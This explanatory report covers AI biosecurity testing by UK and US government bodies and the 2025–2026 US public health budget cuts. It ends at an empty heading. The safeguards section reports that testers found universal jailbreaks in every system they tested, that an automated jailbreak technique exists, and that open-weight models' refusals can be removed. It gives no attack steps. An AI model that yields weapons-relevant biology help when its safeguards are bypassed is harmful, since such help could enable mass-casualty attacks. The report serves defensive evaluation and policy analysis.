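# Government AI-biosecurity programs and the 2025 cuts to public health agencies

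## AI testing bodies, public health agencies and what a link between them would mean

AI-biology testing checks whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm and whether their developers' safeguards work. The United States and Britain both announced government bodies for this testing in November 2023. In 2025 the United States cut staff, grants and contracts at its public health agencies and most of its global health aid, and other donor countries cut aid too. The timing could mean that governments gave up protection against diseases people already have in order to protect against a future AI-assisted attack. It could also be a coincidence, with different officials making the decisions for unrelated reasons.

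### Who tests AI models for biological risk

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge and practical skill that few people have, and one fear is that an AI model could supply part of both. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Another fear is that AI tools that work on biological data could design dangerous DNA sequences that suppliers' screening software fails to recognize. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes both concerns but cautions that someone must still make and test an AI-generated design in a laboratory, and it may not work. Governments test AI models because argument alone cannot settle how serious the risk is, and because some of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers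 about weapons is classified. No federal law gives a US agency broad powers over AI, so American testing relies largely on voluntary agreements with companies.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. NIST's official page for the center now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) describes a September 2026 White House directive on federal agencies' use of the term "super intelligence", which probably led to the new name. The center leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, including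 biosecurity.

Classified work involves other departments. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to Lawfare, it assigned cyber threats to the National Security Agency (NSA), nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department, and chemical and biological threats to Homeland Security. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) also lists a pilot program at the Energy Department for classified biological tests, and a joint plan for such tests by Energy, Homeland Security and the institute that became CAISI.

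A month later the institute formed a taskforce to coordinate testing across the government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, with the NSA; the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and one health agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH was still on the membership list that NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee in March 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a June 2026 executive order from President Donald Trump also has the NSA decide which models are advanced enough to fall under a voluntary arrangement for submitting them to the government.

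Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their release and reports having more than 100 technical staff. Ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government put chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study and promised that it would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory. Its employees include weapons inspectors, code breakers and public health researchers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

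### What public health agencies do in an outbreak

Outbreaks are often discovered when a local clinic or hospital reports unusual cases to a city, county or state health department. These departments rely on federal support. *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 72% of local departments received federal preparedness money through their states.

Agencies within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) do most of the federal work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease at home and abroad, helps identify pathogens, and sends investigators, including members of its Epidemic Intelligence Service. NIH funds and conducts research behind new vaccines and treatments, much of it through its infectious disease institute, NIAID. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) organizes federal medical help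 and manages the national stockpile of supplies. Within ASPR, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics for outbreaks and attacks). Few companies would pay the full cost of developing a treatment for a disease that may never appear, so BARDA shares the cost and provides expertise before and after approval. An ASPR spokesperson told Feller that the products BARDA has supported include 24 vaccines and 28 therapeutics with regulatory approval.

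The World Health Organization (WHO) collects and shares outbreak reports, laboratory samples and early genetic sequences from its member states. The United States withdrew from the WHO in January 2026. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for health workers, laboratories and emergency response in poorer countries until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN bodies and private funders, helps lower-income countries pay for routine vaccines. It also funds emergency stockpiles of vaccines against diseases such as Ebola and cholera.

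Little of this work depends on where a disease came from. At first, a deliberate release might well look like any other cluster of unexplained illness, and the same local health department would receive the report.

### How US agencies gain and lose money

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress sets the actual funding, called the enacted budget, through twelve appropriations bills. Both chambers must pass these bills and the president must sign them, in principle before the fiscal year begins on October 1. When the bills are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which usually keeps funding at the previous year's levels.

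A headline about a proposed cut is evidence of what a president wants, but not of what an agency has lost, because the law Congress passes can differ greatly from the president's request. For fiscal year 2026, for example, Trump asked for $1.450 trillion in base discretionary funding, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, while House appropriators planned for $1.598 trillion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2025).

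The appropriations committees divide the total among twelve subcommittees, which each write a bill. The Labor-HHS-Education bill funds most HHS agencies, but not the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026). The Commerce-Justice-Science bill funds NIST, and therefore CAISI, and a separate bill funds foreign aid. For fiscal year 2026, Congress enacted $194.9 billion for Labor-HHS-Education and $78.0 billion for Commerce-Justice-Science, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026).

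An agency can lose funds that Congress has already approved if they are canceled through a rescission. Because a law granted the funds, only another law can cancel them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process*. A president can propose a rescission but cannot complete one alone.

An agency can hold back grant money it already has, or cancel a grant partway through, without a vote in Congress. Federal law limits when an administration can do this, and those who lose money can sue, as sixteen states did over cuts at the National Science Foundation (NSF). But a laboratory may have to stop work long before a court rules, and many appropriations expire if the agency has not committed them by the end of the fiscal year.

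Agencies can lose staff in a similar way. A reduction in force is a formal layoff, in which an agency abolishes positions and notifies the people who hold them. Agencies also shrink through resignation offers, early retirements and unfilled vacancies, which layoff counts don't include. Layoff notices can also overstate the loss. In October 2025, CDC notified about 1,300 employees and withdrew some 700 of the notices a day later, according to news reports that Feller cites.

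An agency can shrink while its enacted budget stays level. In March 2025 Congress funded the rest of the fiscal year with a full-year continuing resolution. On April 1 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a 25% staff reduction at CDC and a 35% reduction in contracts across HHS, neither of which Congress had voted for. The appropriations tables therefore leave out most of what happened that spring, and a reader relying only on the president's request could mistake cuts that Congress later refused for completed ones.

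### The position at the end of 2024

In 2023, the federal government was building up AI testing and pandemic preparedness together. Biden's executive order on AI that October required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also began a federal framework for synthesis screening, in which DNA and RNA suppliers check what is ordered and who orders it. By the end of 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes had jointly tested models before release, and an international network of such institutes had first met in San Francisco.

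The White House also had a pandemic office, which Congress had required in a 2022 law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) announced the launch of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, with the retired general Paul Friedrichs as its first director. It had a small coordinating staff. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a 2024 peak of 15 employees, while a former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, recalls more than 20 experts. The office led the domestic response to avian influenza and a new strain of mpox, and mapped government-wide spending on medical countermeasures.

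The office also had duties involving AI. Under the 2023 order, its director was to receive a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity and yearly reports on how well synthesis screening held up under testing. Under the 2024 memorandum, the office had 540 days, or until April 2026, to help write guidance on biological research done by computer. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, HHS and other departments were also to support the use of AI for screening tools and medical countermeasures. On paper, then, AI-biosecurity policy and public health overlapped in this White House office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, and the office had lost all its staff by the middle of that year.

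### Three senses of a link, and the alternative

A claim that AI testing came at the expense of public health could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

A link could mean a **direct transfer**, in which a government takes money or staff from public health and gives them to AI testing. This is the easiest kind of link to check. Moving funds between departments requires legal authority, and moving them between accounts within an agency generally requires notifying the appropriations committees. A transfer of any size should therefore leave a document behind, such as a clause in a bill, a notice to Congress, or an order assigning CDC employees to the Commerce Department. Separate accounts with no movement between them would be evidence against a transfer, as would records showing that the health money expired or went elsewhere. AISI employs public health researchers, but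 this is little evidence either way, because a scientist changing jobs is not a government transfer.

Two programs can compete for money without any being transferred between them if they fall under a **shared ceiling**, a single spending limit that leaves less for one when the other gets more. In fiscal year 2025, a statutory cap limited base discretionary spending to $1.606 trillion, with automatic cuts if Congress exceeded it. Fiscal year 2026 had no enforceable cap, but the committees still divided a planned total among their bills. A shared ceiling alone is weak evidence that AI funding displaced health funding, because every program under it competes with every other. CAISI competes most directly with the agencies in its own bill, which include NASA, the FBI and, closer to biology, NSF. Better evidence would be a deliberate trade, such as a committee lowering a health allocation to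 make room for AI, or a budget official describing the choice that way. Health money that Congress approved but the administration left unspent would be evidence against such a trade, since a ceiling cannot explain why an agency failed to use funds it already had under that ceiling.

**Shared reasoning** is a looser connection, in which the same political ideas lead officials to support AI testing and cut public health, even if the two budgets are unrelated. An official might believe, for example, that government should guard against weapons and foreign rivals and leave disease control to others. Good evidence would be the same people using the same argument for both decisions, preferably in documents from the time. It would count against this link if different officials made the two decisions and gave unrelated arguments. Public statements are imperfect evidence because the reason an official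 gives may not be the one that drove the decision. This link is also the easiest to claim too broadly, since almost any two policies of one administration have some idea in common. The shared idea therefore has to be specific enough that the two decisions could have contradicted it.

The alternative is that the two policies were separate decisions with their own causes and happened to overlap in time. Failing to find a link supports this only weakly, because budget talks inside a government are mostly private. Stronger evidence would be cases where one policy appears without the other, such as a donor that cut health aid but had no AI testing program to pay for, or a government that expanded both at once. The Biden administration did the latter, building the American testing institute and the pandemic office within about a year of each other, so AI testing did not begin as a replacement for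 pandemic preparedness. This does not settle whether the policies were linked under the next administration, which inherited both and could treat them differently.

**Dependence** means that AI-biosecurity work needs a functioning public health system to be of use. This is a claim about consequences, so it can hold whichever of these explanations is right. Friedrichs has since led a working group on biodefense, the government's effort to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Friedrichs's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* treats natural, accidental and deliberate threats as a single task, with disease surveillance and response among the things to repair. If that is right, cuts at CDC weaken the defense against an AI-assisted attack even if nobody who made them was thinking about AI. Evidence for dependence would be AI-biosecurity programs that stall without health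 agencies' data, laboratories or staff, or outbreaks in which new tools gave a warning but nobody was there to act on it. Dependence is unlikely to be total, because a model that refuses to help with a pathogen gives the same protection however many epidemiologists CDC employs. The epidemiologists matter when the refusal fails or the attacker never needed the model.

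## How governments test AI models for biological risk and what they have found

Because testers cannot have volunteers build a biological weapon, they test smaller parts of the work, mostly with harmless substitutes, and use the results to estimate what a real attacker could do. The cheapest tests only ask a model questions. More expensive ones give people access to a model and measure what they achieve with it. Separate safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model answer questions it should refuse.

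UK AISI has published the fullest government results on biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems, including models released as late as October 2025. The report came out in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

### Questions, protocols and troubleshooting

In a question-set test, specialists write difficult questions and human experts answer them to set a baseline for the models. AISI's biology set has more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with biology PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below that baseline in 2022 and passed it in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored about 60% above it, or roughly 61% of the available marks.

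A high score means that a model has knowledge few people have. It does not measure whether a person without that knowledge would know what to ask or could act on the answer.

Troubleshooting tests better reflect the help a beginner needs, because laboratory work often goes wrong. The tester describes a failed or stalled experiment and asks the model what to do next. Human experts scored 44% on AISI's biology version. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did so, the best by almost 90%. Another version adds photographs like those a confused novice might take, such as one of a dish of bacterial colonies. Models overtook the experts on that version in mid-2025.

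UK AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Graders score each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. AISI checked the scores by having selected protocols carried out in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AI models do much of the grading in these tests, and AISI lists the reliability of these graders as a problem it is still working on.

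AI agents, which use tools and work through a task in several steps, had weaker results in 2025. They could find the genetic sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to complete a whole DNA design. By June 2026 they had improved. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, compared agents with PhD biologists on computer-based parts of viral DNA assembly. Leading models consistently matched or beat the biologists where the procedure was well documented, but results were mixed where the task took biological creativity.

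Once every leading model beats the experts on a question set, passing it no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, so the set is much less useful as a warning. This is one reason testers have turned to trials with people.

### Trials with and without AI

An uplift trial randomly gives some participants access to an AI model, while the others have only the internet. The internet-only group matters because a model that only repeats what people could find with a search engine adds little risk.

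In UK AISI's trial, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The ratio between the groups' success rates would be smaller than 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high. UK AISI does not give the actual success rates or the number of participants alongside the result.

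Someone must still carry out a feasible protocol in the laboratory. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with an AI model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that consulting the model more caused the success, since a more determined participant might both ask more questions and do better work.

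Few controlled trials have taken place in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a marker protein, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The paper warns that such studies can take months to plan and run, a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months.

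Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience and about four-fifths of whom were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

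The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off, so the trial measured the models' abilities, not their safeguards. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Together, the five tasks used a harmless virus to model how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

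| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. The cell-growing result looks better for AI, but it reaches conventional statistical significance only among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. That comparison is less reliable than the one covering all participants, because people chose whether to keep attending after learning which group they were in.

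Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers the chance of success) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

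### Why the laboratory result differs from the written tests

Laboratory work takes manual skill and judgment that people usually learn by watching and practicing. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

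Written tests also tend to overstate how useful a model is to beginners. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may leave out an important detail and then not notice that the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which conflicts with AISI's observation about people who consulted the model more. The two groups of researchers used different tasks, and AISI has published too little about its studies to explain the difference in results.

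A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failure to the models. It re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original coding, 56 participants had requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and the same 12 successes are 41% of that group. The models had often given bad advice on these choices, which required no manual skill. Some of the people misled by that advice might have failed later anyway, so 41% is the most favorable estimate of success at the bench.

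Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and the research organization RAND, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, make a broader argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on their own laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and that governments should not rely on inexperience to prevent misuse. This is expert opinion and has less weight than a trial, but it is a reason to be less reassured by the 2025 result.

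Other features of the trial made the work easier than an attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and attempted the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. The trial also did not cover what an attacker would have to do after producing a virus. Its result is good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into capable virologists within eight weeks, but poor evidence about models released since or people who already have some training.

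### Checks on safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate systems that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. To test these defenses, AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of forbidden request. By the time of the Trends Report, they had found one in every system they had tested, and the answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

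Breaking the safeguards of the best-defended models now takes more effort. UK AISI tested two leading models released six months apart with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Biology is among the most heavily defended subjects, and safeguards in other subjects improved more slowly. Protection depended on how much work the company had put into its defenses, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

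The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model may already be a less useful measure of its safeguards, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got around its biology safeguards. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

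The main practical advantage of safeguard tests over tests of ability is that they can lead directly to fixes. From May to August 2025, AISI staff tried to get past the safeguards on prototypes of OpenAI's products, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

Such repairs do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Much of CAISI's published work focuses on Chinese open-weight models. In its clearest recent biology result, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

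The test scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A model could do badly by giving confident but wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence of how much GLM-5.2 would help an attacker. CAISI also regards its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since someone running it on their own computers can remove its refusals altogether.

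CAISI's published tests of Chinese models' biology capabilities are even more limited. For GLM-5.2, it reports general science benchmarks. On one that combines physics, chemistry and biology, the model scored 74.5%, compared with 79% to 83% for three leading American models. CAISI used the same benchmark in its 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores do not isolate biology, let alone the parts of it relevant to weapons. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks.

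The AI Security Institute's most recent biology work is on specialized models. In October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous data before training. The filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training by a user might undo it. A second study that month tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it seems to.

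### How the American mandate grew

In late 2024, the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The interagency taskforce, TRAINS, let the US institute draw on other departments' weapons expertise.

This work continued after the institute became CAISI in June 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan expanded it a month later. According to Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the plan called for CAISI to work with agencies that have biological expertise to evaluate leading models for national security risks, and to keep those evaluations up to date. It also called for CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden vulnerabilities, which helps explain the series of reports on Chinese models.

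Hopkins welcomed the wider role but warned against trying to test everything. Dozens of biology evaluations would be expensive to maintain and could draw attention to lesser dangers, so she advised CAISI to start with pandemic-scale risks. She also wanted it to examine a small number of specialized biological models. She argued that a chatbot mainly increases the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while a biological model might help create a new one that existing vaccines and drugs cannot stop.

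In May 2026, leading American developers agreed to submit models to the government before release for tests covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By then the White House was considering stronger measures. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this shift to models that could find software flaws unusually quickly, especially Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require vetting, and proposed a voluntary system using tools that CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency already had.

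Trump signed Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2. It set up a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which the NSA's director can designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. Agencies had until August 1 to design the arrangement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

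That threshold does not include biology, so a model with exceptional biological knowledge but ordinary hacking skills would not be a covered model under the order. CAISI can still test such a model under its voluntary agreements, and the detailed framework may go further than the order. Nobody outside the process can check whether it does, because the administration completed the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Critics also doubt that companies are free to decline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

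Testing more models does not determine what happens when a model does badly. Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need to agree in advance on clear triggers for action.

### How much of the testing is public

Outsiders cannot tell what share of government biology testing is classified. Governments publish little of it, and their published work on AI testing covers other subjects more. AISI's blog for 2026 includes about a dozen posts on cyber capabilities and cyberattacks but only two on biology, both from October 26. CAISI's recent reports on Chinese models also cover cyber more than biology.

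Even the published work leaves a lot out. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and does not identify the models behind most of its biology scores. CAISI keeps its biology questions private and does not say how many there are, although it says its comparable cyber set has 30. There are good reasons for this secrecy, because a list of the questions that worry weapons experts would help an attacker, and developers could train a model to do well on a test they had seen. But it also prevents other scientists from repeating the work or judging how hard the questions were.

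The classified part includes the biological tests that the 2024 memorandum called for. Those tests may have found dangers missing from public reports, or they may have found very little. An official who cites secret results to justify a policy may be right, but the public cannot evaluate the claim.

### What the results can tell a government

Governments can use tests to learn which steps toward a weapon a model makes easier, how quickly that is changing, and whether a company's safeguards need more work before release. The current evidence supports concern on all three points. Models surpass most specialists in knowledge and have improved at computer-based design, and experts with enough time have broken the safeguards they have tested. The evidence that beginners can use this help to succeed in the laboratory is much weaker, and the best trial used models that are now more than a year old.

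To make a budget decision, someone would also have to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack, how likely they are to get through the steps that no test covers, and how many people would then fall ill. The number who fall ill depends on how soon doctors notice the outbreak and what treatments exist. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the biological risks of general-purpose AI as one part of prevention, and has separate chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience.

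High uplift would suggest that attacks are becoming easier, which makes disease surveillance more valuable, so it would not justify cutting a surveillance program to pay for more tests. A government has to run the test to learn that the danger is low, so a finding of no uplift would not show that testing wasted money that should have gone to public health. Judging a particular cut requires knowing what the program was preventing and how the money was spent afterwards.

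Test results do not show whether money moved from public health to AI-biology testing or whether the two competed for funding. The history of the testing mandate offers some evidence against the idea that this testing displaced public health. Biology was part of the work from the start, but fear of cyberattacks prompted the largest recent expansion, in June 2026, more than a year after the first large staff cuts at CDC.

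## Cuts at US health agencies as proposed, enacted and carried out

For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut CDC's budget by more than half. Congress refused, but CDC shrank anyway, because the administration was already removing staff and canceling grants on its own authority. Courts and Congress later reversed some of those actions.

### What the president requested and what Congress enacted

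The table shows the NIH and CDC budgets. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from ASPPH, the association of American schools of public health.

| Fiscal year and stage | NIH | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 enacted | $46.8 billion | $9.17 billion |
| 2026 request | $27.9 billion | $4.32 billion |
| 2026 enacted | $47.2 billion | $9.15 billion |
| 2027 request | $41 billion | Down by $0.5 billion or by nearly half (see below) |
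| 2027 House committee bill | $47.4 billion | $8.1 billion |

Congress approved the 2026 health bill in early February 2026, four months into the fiscal year and after two lapses in funding. The bill gave NIH $415 million more than the year before, although the president had wanted to cut its budget by 40%. It provided $116.4 billion for HHS as a whole, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) calculates is 0.2% more than in 2025.

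CDC's budget fell slightly, though sources disagree about how much. ASPPH's figures show a drop of $18 million. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, puts it at $14.5 million, while Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service, counts $230 million, or 3%. CDC receives money through several accounts and transfers, and the three sources probably don't include the same ones. Even the largest figure is less than a twentieth of the cut the president requested.

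According to Faust, a physician who writes about health policy, the House proposed cutting CDC's budget by $1.8 billion and the Senate proposed cutting it by $0.1 billion, so the president's proposed cut of about $5 billion was no longer under discussion when the two chambers negotiated. The final law was much closer to the Senate's position.

The failed request still had some effect. Former HHS officials told Faust that in 2025, CDC held back some job postings and calls for grant proposals in programs the president wanted to end. Agencies normally continue their programs until Congress decides. CDC returned to that practice in 2026, and in July it advertised for a director of its birth defects center, which the president's plan would eliminate.

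### The unfinished 2027 budget

No 2027 budget is in force. Congress passed a stopgap funding bill on September 1, 2026, that runs out on December 11, according to CBS News' *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms*. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers expect to pass another one lasting until February or March. Until then, agencies operate at roughly their 2026 levels, and every 2027 figure is a proposal.

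The president again proposed large cuts in his 2027 budget request, released in April 2026. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) gives a total of $41 billion for NIH and a cut of about $475 million for CDC. COSSA, a consortium of social science associations, puts the same CDC cut at nearly half. Both may be right, because the request would move many CDC programs into a new agency, the Administration for a Healthy America. The smaller figure probably excludes those programs, while the larger one counts them as losses to CDC. The request would also increase CDC's spending on emerging infectious diseases.

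The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill on June 9 by 34 votes to 28, rejecting the new agency and the large NIH cut (*Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee announced $48.8 billion for NIH, but the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) divides this into $47.4 billion for NIH's base budget and $1.5 billion for the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research.

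CDC would lose about $1 billion under the House bill, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC* (2026). But the House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) lists an extra $184 million for CDC's readiness and response programs. It also includes full funding for Biothreat Radar, a program the president requested for detecting new and especially dangerous pathogens early.

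The draft that Senate appropriators released on November 16 would raise NIH's budget by $500 million, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against research cuts, finds in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the Senate would keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. The Senate draft has $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding for labor, health and education together, compared with $189.3 billion in the House bill.

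Measured consistently, the president's proposed cut to HHS is much deeper than the House committee's, although the reported totals are similar. AABB reports that the president requested $111.1 billion, and the committee reports providing $110.8 billion. These totals aren't directly comparable because AABB describes the request as a 12.5% reduction, which implies a 2026 starting point of about $127 billion, while the committee's starting point is about $115 billion. The difference is probably due to agencies funded through other bills, such as the Food and Drug Administration.

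### Biodefense money within ASPR

ASPR holds much of the civilian money for responding to a biological attack. Its main programs, in millions of dollars, appear in ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*:

| Program | 2025 | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA (developing countermeasures) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield (buying countermeasures) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
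| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Hospital Preparedness Program grants | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| ASPR total | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

(ASPR prints the 2025 total again for 2026, apparently by mistake. The total here adds the stated cut of $355.5 million to the 2027 request.)

Congress gave BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile small increases for 2026. The 2027 request would cut all three, though by less than the table suggests. BARDA's budget would fall by $396 million, but about $105 million of that would move to a new office that pays BARDA's staff, leaving a real cut of about $290 million. The stockpile's salaries would move to that office too.

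The request also raises the "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" budget line from $10 million to $327 million. This increase could mislead, because ASPR's description of it is mostly about making drug ingredients, antibiotics and intravenous fluids in the United States. Those supplies would help in an outbreak, but they don't replace new vaccines or treatments for a pathogen that has none.

The Hospital Preparedness Program pays states and some large cities to organize hospitals, ambulance services and health departments into regional groups that plan for emergencies together. The president has proposed ending it and transferring related work to a CDC grant program for health departments. The same proposal would end the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 local units and costs $6.2 million a year. It would also shrink the federal system of deployable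 medical teams, but would largely preserve the network of hospitals that can treat patients with diseases such as Ebola.

House appropriators mostly agree with the president about hospital preparedness. Their bill would cut its funding by $237 million, according to Rock-Torcivia, and ASPR's overall budget by $44 million. But it would add $105 million for medical countermeasures, for which the president wants less money. The stopgap still funds hospitals' 2026 grants, so ending the program remains a proposal.

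### Layoffs, reversals and court rulings

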